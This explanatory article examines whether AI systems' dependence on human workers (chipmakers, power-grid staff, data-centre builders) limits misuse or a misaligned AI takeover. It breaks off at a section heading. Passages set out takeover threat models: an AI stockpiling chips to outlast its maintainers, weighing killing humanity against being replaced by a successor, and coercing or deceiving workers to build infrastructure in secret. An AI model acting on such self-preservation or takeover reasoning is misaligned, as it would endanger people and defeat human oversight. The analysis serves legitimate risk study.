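# Whether dependence on human labour limits what misused or misaligned AI systems can do

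## The claim, and how human labour could limit harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on chips in data centres. People make the chips, operate the power stations that supply the data centres and repair the buildings. People also do much of the physical work that a harmful plan may involve, such as technicians who work on a weapon or soldiers who help seize power. Some authors conclude that this dependence on human labour limits how much harm an AI system, or a person using one, can do. Others reply that such a system or person can replace the helpers with machines, or hire, deceive or coerce them.

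Here, a harmful plan's "labour constraint" means the limit it faces because it needs human workers. How tight this constraint is depends on the plan. A coup may need thousands of people to go along with it, while an email fraud may need only the person who starts it.

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with the help of an AI system. A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The extreme outcome is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over society that people cannot take back. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a similar distinction in his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). His example of "bad actors" is someone who uses a future chatbot to design a virus deadlier than Ebola with symptoms that take three months to appear. Under "alien intelligence", he includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's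 question of how people could keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves.

Misuse always involves at least one willing human, who can do physical work and may have money, colleagues or authority over other people. A misaligned AI starts with none of these and has to find helpers from scratch. To keep running, it also needs the AI production chain (the mines, chip factories, power plants and data centres, with their suppliers) to keep working, whereas a human attacker may not care whether any computers still run after the attack.

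A critical sector is an industry, such as electricity, water, food, transport or health care, whose failure quickly endangers lives or stops other industries. A country cannot go a week without water, for example. This urgency gives workers in critical sectors unusual leverage, and it also makes the sectors attractive targets.

### How needing workers can stop a plan

Workers can delay a harmful plan by refusing to do a job it requires. They will only refuse if they have some idea of what the work is for or object to it on other grounds, and refusing only causes a delay if no substitute is available. Splitting the job into small, innocent-looking pieces weakens this protection considerably, since the person who rents out a warehouse or delivers a pump may never learn why anyone wanted it.

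Workers can also report what they see. One person can do this secretly while still working, and a call to the police could threaten a plan that would survive a resignation. But a report only helps if it reaches someone with the power and the will to act on it. Reporting therefore helps a lot against a hidden plot but very little against a government that is carrying out its plan openly.

A shortage of skilled workers limits a plan even when every worker is willing. Much skilled work rests on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and never fully write down, so recruits cannot become turbine mechanics just by reading a manual, and training them takes years. The existing experts already have jobs, and if a large share of a small profession suddenly changes employer, somebody will probably notice.

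A harmful plan can also destroy the labour it depends on, even if nobody chooses to resist. A misaligned AI that released a lethal virus would kill the technicians who keep its data centres running, and the people who supply those technicians with food and spare parts. An actor has reason to hold back only if it foresees this consequence and wants to continue afterwards. That reason would disappear with what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with the machines and industry to maintain and copy themselves if all humans were gone.

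### Three ways round the limit

A planner can replace the workers with machines. Where this succeeds completely it removes every obstacle just described, because a machine under the planner's control has no conscience and no telephone, and its skill can be copied. (Partial replacement is a more complicated matter, and most of the economics below is about it.)

A planner can instead recruit the workers through pay, persuasion, deceit or force. This overcomes their refusal to help, and keeps them from reporting the plan for as long as the pay, deception or threat works. It helps less when skills are scarce, because a higher salary can draw an expert away from another employer but doesn't increase the number of experts.

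The remaining option is to act quickly. If the harm is over before stocks of fuel, food and spare parts run out, the planner needs only the people who take part in the act itself and can accept that things later break down. This is no added drawback for a human attacker with no interest in the aftermath, but a misaligned AI that wanted to survive would need some replacement for its human maintainers ready before the stocks ran out.

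### Why a small human share can still stop the process

An essential task is one without which the whole process stops, however well the other tasks go. The simplest model of a process made up of such tasks sets output equal to the smallest of its parts:

$$Y=\min(Y_1,Y_2,\dots,Y_n)$$

Suppose a factory has 20 tasks, each of which has to be done once for every unit it makes. Machines do 19 of them and could handle 1,000 units a day. People do the twentieth and can handle 100. The factory therefore makes 100 units a day, and the people can shut it down by going home, even though machines do 95% of the tasks.

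Economists call such tasks weak links, or O-ring tasks. The second name comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer and refers to the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones's other examples are the supply chains that broke down during the Covid-19 pandemic and the machines from the Dutch company ASML that chip factories depend on.

The fullest recent treatment is by Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a softer version of the minimum rule:

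$$Y=\left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},\qquad \sigma<1$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero the formula becomes the minimum rule. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3, which allows some substitution but keeps every task essential. Output falls to zero if any one task does, and it stays finite even with infinite amounts of all the other tasks. By their rough estimate, cognitive work that a person could do at a computer makes up a third of the US economy. If machines did all of it infinitely well, output would rise by only about 18%. If machines did 95% of all tasks infinitely well and people kept the rest, output would rise by a factor of $20^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, or about 3.6. After that the economy would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%. Jones and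 Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night as examples of work that may stay with people for decades.

Jones and Tonetti's historical figures suggest that the share of tasks that are automated reveals little about how much an economy depends on people. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, the share of income going to the owners of capital rose only from 35% to 42%, so workers still received well over half. The task shares should be treated with some caution, because Jones and Tonetti got them by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". Several of their results change a lot if automation was really half as fast as they estimate.

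Two qualifications apply when using this model to assess harmful plans. First, it describes a whole economy and does not account for the delay before a stoppage takes effect. In the formula, a missing task stops output at once, but a real power station whose maintenance crew walks out keeps generating until something fails, and a fast plan needs power only until then. Second, which tasks are essential depends on the goal. In *Discussion*, a comment on related work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that output could grow without bound even if machines took over only a sufficient subset of tasks, and they give professional sport as an example of work that would stay human. A misaligned AI that only wanted to keep its data centres running could do without sport and most of the rest of the consumer economy. It would depend on fewer essential tasks than Jones and Tonetti model,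 though these include chipmaking and electrical work, and some are very hard.

Weak links can also help an attacker. In the essay version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI system to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The labour constraint should therefore be much tighter for plans to build, govern or maintain something, which need every task in a chain to succeed, than for plans that only destroy, which need just one task in someone else's chain to fail.

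### Whether the last human tasks will go

Jones and Tonetti leave open whether people will keep their 5%. They run their model with some tasks that machines can never do, with no such tasks, and with a human share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it. When they calibrate the model to past data on US private business, the growth paths in these cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. People would then be unable to tell from growth statistics that the last human tasks were about to disappear.

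In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of computing power is enough to do any kind of work, with robots where the work is physical, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. His candidates for bottlenecks include food, energy, the upkeep of infrastructure, logistics, national security and policing, a list that overlaps heavily with the critical sectors. He counts hospitality, the arts and design as supplementary.

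Restrepo proves that, in his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If only people did one of the bottleneck tasks, their fixed numbers would hold back the rest of the economy, and the gain from using computers for that task would rise until it exceeded any finite cost. People may still work alongside the machines, but growth no longer depends on them. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that "we would not be missed" in the world he models.

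Restrepo and Jones and Tonetti hardly disagree about the economics. Restrepo assumes that machines can eventually do every task, and when Jones and Tonetti assume this too, human labour stops limiting production in their model as well. The wider debate is mostly about timing. Even if the whole economy automates at the pace of the computer industry, Jones and Tonetti's model puts the growth explosion only around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that machines will take over tasks earlier than Jones allows for, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Thompson and his co-authors lean towards slower automation. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision can already do, which finds that human labour stays cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

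That last argument is weaker for harmful plans than for ordinary business. A firm automates when the machine is cheaper, but a conspirator might pay ten times a worker's wage for a machine that can't talk to the police. Conspirators could therefore replace workers well before it makes commercial sense.

### What the last workers earn, and what power they have

Most of these models predict that as long as people still do an essential task, automating other tasks makes them more valuable. In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) states that automating some steps of a complex task raises the demand for human work on the other steps, while automating all of them reduces it. Jones uses radiology as an example. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, on higher pay, because reading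 scans is only one part of the job. Jones expects Uber drivers to do worse, since AI may take over everything they do.

Workers who do the last unautomated tasks would be very well paid. In the Jones and Tonetti scenario where people keep a few tasks forever, capital's share of income falls to zero and all income goes to labour. Restrepo also predicts extra pay for workers with the only skill that can relieve a bottleneck, but only until a machine learns the last of their tasks. Their pay then drops to the cost of the computing power that would replace them. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), total wages rise with automation at first, reach a peak and then fall, with rapid changes once the economy crosses certain thresholds.

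The change can also be abrupt within a single workplace. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply together to determine output. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time to do the others well, and their income can rise. But automating the tasks one at a time may not be profitable, so a firm may have to automate several at once or none. Machines can therefore improve steadily for years with little visible effect and then displace people suddenly.

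High pay also encourages automation. In the Jones and Tonetti model, a firm hands a task to a machine once the machine's productivity per dollar matches the worker's, so every rise in wages brings that point closer. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, find that firms particularly automate jobs that pay workers more than they could get elsewhere. Workers in the remaining tasks also face competition from other people. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, assumes that workers who lose one task can move freely into those that remain. The faster real workers can do this, the less scarce labour for the remaining tasks is, but tacit knowledge slows this movement.

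Workers' pay does not measure their power to stop something. Restrepo, like Jones and Tonetti, assumes competitive markets in which workers don't withhold labour as a group, so neither model includes strikes. A well-paid worker also has more to lose by refusing. Wages follow a worker's contribution only while the surrounding institutions remain intact. Thompson and his co-authors warn that the owners of AI systems might use their wealth to gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer receive what their work is worth.

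### The arithmetic of refusal

The essential-task model treats the people who hold a task as a block, but each can refuse or report individually, so their number matters a great deal. Suppose each worker on a plan independently refuses or reports with probability 1%, and a single refusal or report is enough to stop the plan. With $n$ workers, the plan goes through with probability $0.99^n$, which is about 0.00004 (one in 23,000) for 1,000 workers, 0.61 for 50 and 0.90 for 10. On these assumptions, a plan that would almost certainly fail with 1,000 workers is more likely than not to go through with 50, even though each remaining worker is as scrupulous as before.

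The 1% figure is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it. If a planner screens recruits and lowers it to 0.1%, a plan with 1,000 workers succeeds 37% of the time.

The assumption that workers refuse independently is the worse one. Workers on the same plan hear the same cover story, answer to the same bosses and watch what their colleagues do, so they tend to refuse together or not at all. Suppose that in three cases out of four the cover story works and nobody refuses, while in the fourth it fails and each worker refuses with probability 4%. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but the plan with 1,000 workers now succeeds about 75% of the time. If one refusal is enough to stop the plan, correlation therefore helps the planner, and 0.00004 is far too low an estimate of the chance of success.

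The effect reverses when the plan can absorb some losses. Suppose the planner has 20 spare workers, so that only the twenty-first refusal is fatal, and nobody goes to the police. If workers refuse independently at a rate of 1%, the planner expects to lose about ten people, and the plan succeeds more than 99% of the time. With the shared cover story, it again succeeds only about 75% of the time, because some 40 people walk out together when the story fails. Independent refusals therefore do almost nothing to stop a plan with spare workers, and the protection comes from the chance that many workers refuse at once. Spare workers don't protect the plan against a report to someone who can act, however.

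### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Much of the public argument about AI and work uses a single number, the share of tasks that machines do or could do. Estimates of task exposure, for example, give the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Gans and Goldfarb argue that such averages overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another, and that analysts should look at the structure of the bottlenecks. The share also depends on which list of tasks is used. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal say in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800, and people are still busy.

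The number of people a harmful plan still needs is separate from the share of its tasks that machines do. A process that is 95% automated may employ ten people or ten thousand, and that number matters more than the percentage for estimating whether refusals could stop the plan. It also matters how easily a planner could win those people over or replace them. Ten technicians with a rare skill and a strong professional code may be a greater obstacle than a thousand guards whom any employer could hire within a month. As machines take over more tasks, a plan needs fewer people, but those who remain may be harder to replace than those who left.

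## The workers who keep AI systems running

If everyone on Earth died, today's AI systems would soon stop working because nobody would be left to keep them running. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, therefore argues that "murdering all humans is suicide" for an AI, and that both sides can lose a conflict. It was responding to a well-known picture of AI takeover from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of the danger. He wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody falling over dead within the same second.

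The electricity grid that supplies the data centres has many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. The chips also wear out. AI Impacts gives graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most AI computing, a working life of about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Its steps are spread around the world, and each has only a few important companies. Much of the knowledge is tacit, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

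### Could an AI manage alone straight away?

AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but the AI couldn't be confident of this without trying them. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never used. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and can't do a chip engineer's job.

The AI could practise first, but AI Impacts thinks this would make it much easier to catch. It is hard to tell whether a very intelligent system is lying about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid. Ordinary commercial automation seems to weaken this argument. A company that hands a chip factory over to AI systems to save money gives them the practice they would need, and nobody would take it for the start of a rebellion.

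The AI could also enslave the workers, or persuade them to help, until it has learned their skills. AI Impacts expects this to be much harder than persuading a small, selected group, because the AI would need all the relevant people, who live all over the world and may not share an ideology. That seems right if the workers know about the plan. But they already work for wages, so an AI that hid its aims wouldn't need to persuade most of them of anything new.

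A commenter on the AI Impacts post agrees that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to stay habitable for people for more than zero days, but thinks the interesting question is how many more. The commenter complains that the post doesn't help answer this because it never tries to solve the AI's problems from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious ways to reduce them.

AI chips last five to seven years, but an AI could stockpile them, so chip wear alone wouldn't necessarily force it to replace its human workers that quickly. Suppose an AI only wanted to stay in existence and could do so on 5% of the world's AI chips. It could switch off the rest and keep them as spares. If stored chips barely deteriorate, the stock would last for 20 working lives, or 100 to 140 years, though something would still have to carry the spares to the racks and plug them in. Electricity and repairs probably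 leave the AI much less time, because it can't stockpile a working grid.

The suicide argument also depends on what the AI expects to happen if it waits. Let $p$ be the chance that it achieves its goals after killing everyone, and $w$ the chance that it achieves them by waiting. Killing everyone serves the AI's goals better than waiting only if $p>w$. AI Impacts gives good reasons to think that $p$ is tiny at present, but $w$ could be tiny too, for instance if the developers are about to replace the system with a successor that has different goals. If $p$ were 2% and $w$ were 1%, an AI that cared only about its goals would do better to kill everyone than to wait. A plan that left the workers alive would probably be better still, so the case against killing everyone early survives in a weaker form.

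### RAND's four conditions

RAND, a US research organisation, found the same dependence while studying whether AI could cause human extinction. It published its report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

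Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it

The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

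The last condition follows from how hard it would be to kill the final survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI trying to cause human extinction would therefore have to keep working after most of its maintainers were dead, and still reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgement that by then the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

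AI Impacts gives a reason why an AI that wanted to survive wouldn't start an attack aimed at human extinction. RAND's argument also applies to an AI that didn't care about surviving, because the AI would stop working before it could finish the attack. But this would mainly protect the last survivors, since the attack could kill most of humanity before the power went out.

Climate heating fits the four conditions less well. According to Vermeer, some industrial gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred megatons of them would make the Earth uninhabitable. Once the gases were in the air, an AI would have little left to do. The Sociable's summary of the report lists the minimum capabilities for this scenario as large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction, and doesn't mention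 surviving without people. The labour constraint applies earlier, while the gases are being made. Producing a few hundred megatons would take a very large workforce that never found out, or never told anyone, what the gas was for.

### What self-sufficient AI would take

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. At the start of 2026 she proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer target for forecasts than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in too many ways. Her test is whether "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died.

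Just to keep running, these systems would have to maintain and eventually replace the power infrastructure, the chips and the buildings that house them. Cotra imagines that, if their hardware were like today's, swarms of robots would do this work under the AI systems' direction.

Making more copies would be easier at first. The systems could compress themselves into smaller models or make their code more efficient, which would let more copies run on the same chips. These savings would eventually run out, and further growth would need more hardware. Robots would then have to mine quartz pure enough for semiconductors, turn it into silicon wafers (the thin discs that chips are made from) and etch circuits onto the wafers using lithography machines, which print the patterns with light. They would also have to build new data centres and power plants.

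To keep growing for a long time, the systems would have to find new materials and energy sources whenever the old ones ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects all this to require science well beyond what people know today.

Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires much more than survival. An AI that could keep one data centre running for 50 years but couldn't build another wouldn't meet it, though it might have enough time to develop the abilities it lacked. The definition is therefore better for asking when AI systems could replace human industry than when they could kill everyone without dooming themselves, a point that could come somewhat sooner.

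Self-sufficiency also depends on what people let AI systems do. If an AI were capable of running power plants but people still ran them, the AI might fail if those people died, because too few robots would be in place to replace them. Cotra thinks, however, that AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers will race to automate as soon as they can, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can buy one or build its own.

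In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets out three thresholds along the path that apply to any industry. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything at all, "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output, as it does in chess. Farming today is below all three. Tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously, but output would fall to zero if nobody could do any farm work, which is the essential-task problem on the scale of an industry.

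Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years after that. Even if AI replaced every AI researcher, it would still need human electricians and chip engineers. She expects the AI production chain to reach these milestones later, once AI systems have learned the physical skills and companies have built enough robots for them to operate.

People may not notice when the chain crosses the adequacy threshold. Cotra expects a period in which robots are everywhere, humans still do odd jobs, and nobody knows how replaceable those humans are. A company would have no reason to test this by sending its whole staff home.

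### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will no longer need humans. Lee is a journalist who has written for years about robots and self-driving cars.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible date | within 5 years | about 20 years |
| Chance within 10 years | more than 50% | very unlikely |
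| Chance within 20 years | – | under 10% |
| Median | under 10 years | 50 years |
| Chance that it never happens | – | 10 to 20% |

Cotra's five-year figure comes from her earlier post, and she gives no separate numbers where the table has a dash. Her forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI systems become much more intelligent overall. She also says that very intelligent systems might bypass robots by developing tiny self-replicating machines that resemble living cells.

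Lee bases his forecast mostly on how long earlier robots took to spread after they first worked. Waymo has working driverless cars but still needs years to build enough of them, get approval from regulators and replace most taxis. Lee thinks robots will need better hands, lower costs and much easier repairs before they can replace people. He expects that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of robots would then take another 10 to 20 years.

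They also disagree about what would count as evidence. Cotra would watch whether machines of any kind take over more of the production chain. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people to load, unload and repair them. He expects companies to expand by adding more of both the machines and the people. He thinks a chip factory could therefore automate quickly for ten years without getting much closer to running without people. He would change his mind if companies began to produce large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoid robots, because these could also do the remaining 1% to 5%.

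Lee's point about the last few per cent seems right for medium-term automation, and economists make the same point about weak links. But it doesn't tell us how long the last few per cent will take to automate. According to Lee, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases about ten years ago. The remaining cases took far longer than people expected, but Waymo solved enough of them to run without drivers.

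### What chip workers know

Lee thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared while the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

Cotra answers that companies could train AI systems on this knowledge while the experts are still at work, because automating their jobs would be profitable. She also answers that the systems could become so good at learning that they read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

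These answers suit different plans. Training on the experts' work requires the experts, their employers and probably several years, so an AI that relied on it would have to keep people alive and cooperative until it was done. An AI could start learning by trial and error after those people were gone, but it would have to relearn the trade without the rest of the world economy, which Lee's survivors would still have. Factory experiments also take time, however fast the AI thinks.

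If Lee's estimate of decades to learn chipmaking also applies to an AI, the AI would have to keep its existing chips working for that long. The rationing described earlier could just about allow this, but it would leave far less computing power for learning. An AI that learned chipmaking in two years would not have this problem. Nobody has tested either case, and Lee says he doesn't know enough about the semiconductor industry to hold a strong view.

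Whether companies will automate this work soon depends partly on what they stand to gain. Lee isn't sure that replacing the staff would be especially profitable. It would save thousands of salaries, but he doubts it would make the factories run dramatically faster. He assumes that they have already automated most routine tasks and keep people to deal with faults, work the night shift and supply expertise that is hard to find elsewhere. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects, and a shortage of trained people is one obstacle to expanding outside Taiwan.

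Cotra makes the stronger argument in this exchange, because in a shortage an extra factory is worth much more than the wages of its staff. The shortage also gives companies a reason to write down their workers' tacit knowledge. But Clara Collier, who conducted the interview, points out that the supply chain has many thousands of components and that some upstream firms have little incentive to automate a tiny, specialised process. Cotra is counting on general-purpose robots to do these jobs without special training for each.

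### How many people AI needs today

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population, and Lee agrees. She wants someone to map the whole production chain, record what humans and robots do at each step, and track how the number of humans shrinks. She suggests starting with questions such as how automated TSMC and the power plants are now. There doesn't seem to be a published count of this kind.

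Far fewer people work directly on AI hardware. The largest chip makers and equipment suppliers each employ tens of thousands of people. In *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates that building each megawatt of new data centre capacity takes about 5 person-years of skilled labour, and each megawatt of new power generation about 6. A one-gigawatt data centre with a matching gigawatt of generation would therefore take about 11,000 person-years to build. The data centre alone would need 1.8 million hours of electricians' work, or roughly 900 electricians working for a year.

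CSIS expects the AI boom to require between 63,000 and 140,000 additional skilled tradespeople in the United States by 2030. Even the higher number is less than 1% of Cotra's guess. These workers build data centres, and a finished data centre needs far fewer people. An AI system could therefore keep running without most of them, but it would need them to expand.

Data centre construction shows how a small group of workers can delay a large investment. Labour is a small part of a data centre's cost, but CSIS estimates that a data centre left idle by a shortage of electricians ties up hundreds of millions of dollars. A new electrician's apprenticeship takes four to five years.

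Some hundreds of thousands of people work directly on AI systems, so a total in the tens of millions has to include suppliers, their suppliers and so on. A crude check is to divide spending by output per worker. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on building and running AI systems, and the average worker in the chain produces $30,000 a year, roughly the world average, this spending supports about 33 million workers. At $180,000, closer to the US average, it supports between 5 and 6 million. Much of the money also goes to chip companies with high profits and few staff, which lowers the number further. Tens of millions is therefore plausible but towards the high end, and several million is equally defensible.

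Economists have a better method. Government input-output tables record how much of each product every industry buys from the others, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses them to estimate how fast an economy with automated labour could reproduce its own machines and buildings. The same tables could produce an estimate of the workers behind AI:

$$L=\ell^{\top}(I-A)^{-1}d$$

The vector $d$ lists what AI companies buy in a year, such as chips and electricity. The matrix $A$ gives the inputs that each product needs, and multiplying $d$ by $(I-A)^{-1}$ gives the total output required across the supply chain, including the chemicals used to make chips and the fuel used to make those chemicals. Multiplying that output by $\ell$, the number of workers per unit of output in each industry, gives the number of workers needed. Standard tables treat long-lived equipment separately, so a full count would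 have to add the people who replace worn-out machines.

But even a perfect version of this count would not quite answer Cotra's question, because a takeover would depend on the smallest group that could keep the chain going. A copper mine with 1,000 workers, for example, might sell 2% of its copper to the AI industry. The formula assigns 20 of the workers to AI, but 20 people probably can't run the mine. If it takes at least 300 to get any copper out, the AI industry depends on 300. The formula also counts people an AI could do without, such as the mine's marketing staff. The smallest workable group could therefore be well above or well below the number of workers that AI spending supports.

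### Whether thousands could be enough

Cotra thinks that, as automation spreads, an AI civilisation might come to depend on millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee disagrees, pointing to miners, loggers, and people who climb telephone poles to replace cables or crawl under buildings to connect them. He argues that a machine may do 99% of such a job, but a person has to be there for the rest, so a supply chain that needs a mineral from a mine in Chile also needs a person at that mine. He first puts the number of people needed in the tens of millions, then says he doesn't know whether it is millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

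The number of sites involved makes it hard to keep AI systems running with a workforce in the low thousands. Globaia's *ai chain*, an online map of the physical supply chain behind AI, shows 109 stages and 394 sites in 15 countries. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, allowing for weekends, holidays and illness. One such post at each site would require nearly 2,000 people, and 100 posts at each site nearly 200,000. The true number of sites is also higher, since 394 can't include every power station, repair depot and telephone pole. A total in the thousands would require sites that run almost entirely without staff, or a much simpler supply chain than today's.

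However, a simpler supply chain is possible. Lee counts the workers of a whole modern civilisation, much of which an AI wouldn't need, and an AI might accept slower chips that are easier to make. Neither Cotra nor Lee works out how much labour this would save.

The map also marks 32 of the 109 stages as chokepoints, where a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Workers at these chokepoints could stop chip production, so a stoppage would take far fewer people than the total suggests. But an AI, or a government working with one, would also know whose cooperation it needed.

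The remaining workers may not need much skill. Cotra describes people with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks a whole society could run like this a decade or more before robots can do everything, if people were willing, though he hopes they wouldn't be. Workers' tacit knowledge would then offer very little protection, since the AI would have that knowledge itself and need people only for physical work. If a worker refused, the AI could use almost anyone nearby instead.

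Cotra wants to know how many people an AI would need to keep it running. She says it really matters for a takeover whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. If it is in the thousands or hundreds, a few people who had changed sides or were acting under threat could be enough.

### Takeover without killing the workers

AI Impacts notes that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, which needs to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone, but it could still have some, just as some humans kill others and then themselves. An AI might also kill its maintainers because it wrongly believed it could do their jobs.

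More importantly, needing human workers may not stop an AI from taking control, because it could keep them working afterwards. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. They could also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing some people into building the necessary infrastructure, perhaps in secret.

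Human conquerors have often relied on the labour of people they defeated. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Almost all its workers were still alive, and the occupiers could use their labour. An AI that won control in a similar way could also use the surviving workers. Even if its goal were to eliminate humanity, it could wait until machines had replaced all the essential workers.

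Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, they lose all meaningful influence over the future, though they may still live in material comfort. A collapse would probably break the AI production chain too, so an AI that wanted to survive would have much the same reason to avoid it as to avoid extinction. That reason would not apply to disempowerment, because power plants and chip factories could keep their staff.

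An AI in control of such a society would have to keep its workers fed, healthy and working for as long as it needed them. They could still threaten to stop, but only if they could organise without the AI finding out and were willing to go without electricity themselves.

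## Electricity and other essential services

Data centres need a constant supply of electricity, and so do the water pumps, hospitals and freezers that keep their workers alive. A misaligned AI that wanted to stay in existence would therefore need power workers to keep working, and they could obstruct it by stopping. They could also obstruct an attacker who wanted a long blackout, by restoring the supply.

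### Who keeps the power on

About 43,700 people in the United States operate power stations or direct the flow of electricity, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*. About 8,600 are dispatchers, who route power through the network from control rooms. They issue the switching orders that send current around a line under repair, and they respond when a line or transformer fails, because one failure can set off others. Another 5,200 people operate nuclear reactors, and 29,800 operate other kinds of power plant. They start and stop the machinery, monitor the instruments and make rounds to check the equipment.

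Line crews are a much larger group, with 127,400 jobs in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*. They climb poles and towers, string cables, and replace faulty switches and transformers. After a storm they may work long hours for days in a row. Substation technicians repair the equipment where lines meet and voltages change. Wagedex's *Electrical and Electronics Repairers, Powerhouse, Substation, and Relay*, a web page that repackages official statistics, lists 20,720 of them in 2023.

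These jobs together employ fewer than 200,000 people, or about one American in 1,800. That count excludes the engineers, fuel suppliers and equipment makers who support them.

No utility has tested how long it could run without its dispatchers, plant operators, line crews or substation technicians, but their duties suggest a rough order in which customers would notice their absence. Customers would probably notice the loss of dispatchers first. Automatic equipment already balances supply and demand from second to second and cuts off faulty lines, so a grid without dispatchers might run for hours on a quiet day, but a failure that a dispatcher would have contained could spread within minutes. A power plant without operators would probably run until a fault shut it down or its fuel needed attention, which might take hours or days. Without line crews, customers would notice little until the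 next storm, but those who lost power then wouldn't get it back. Substation equipment fails slowly, so customers might not notice the technicians' absence for months.

A plan that takes a day therefore needs only dispatchers and plant operators, and perhaps not even them. An AI that wanted to run for years would need all four groups, or machines that could do their work. If it used data centres with their own power stations next door, it would no longer need the dispatchers or most of the lines, but somebody would still have to operate and repair the power stations.

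Replacing these workers with other people would be slow. Plant operators and dispatchers typically need several years of training and experience on site, and line workers' training programmes last up to three years.

### Living at work in 2020

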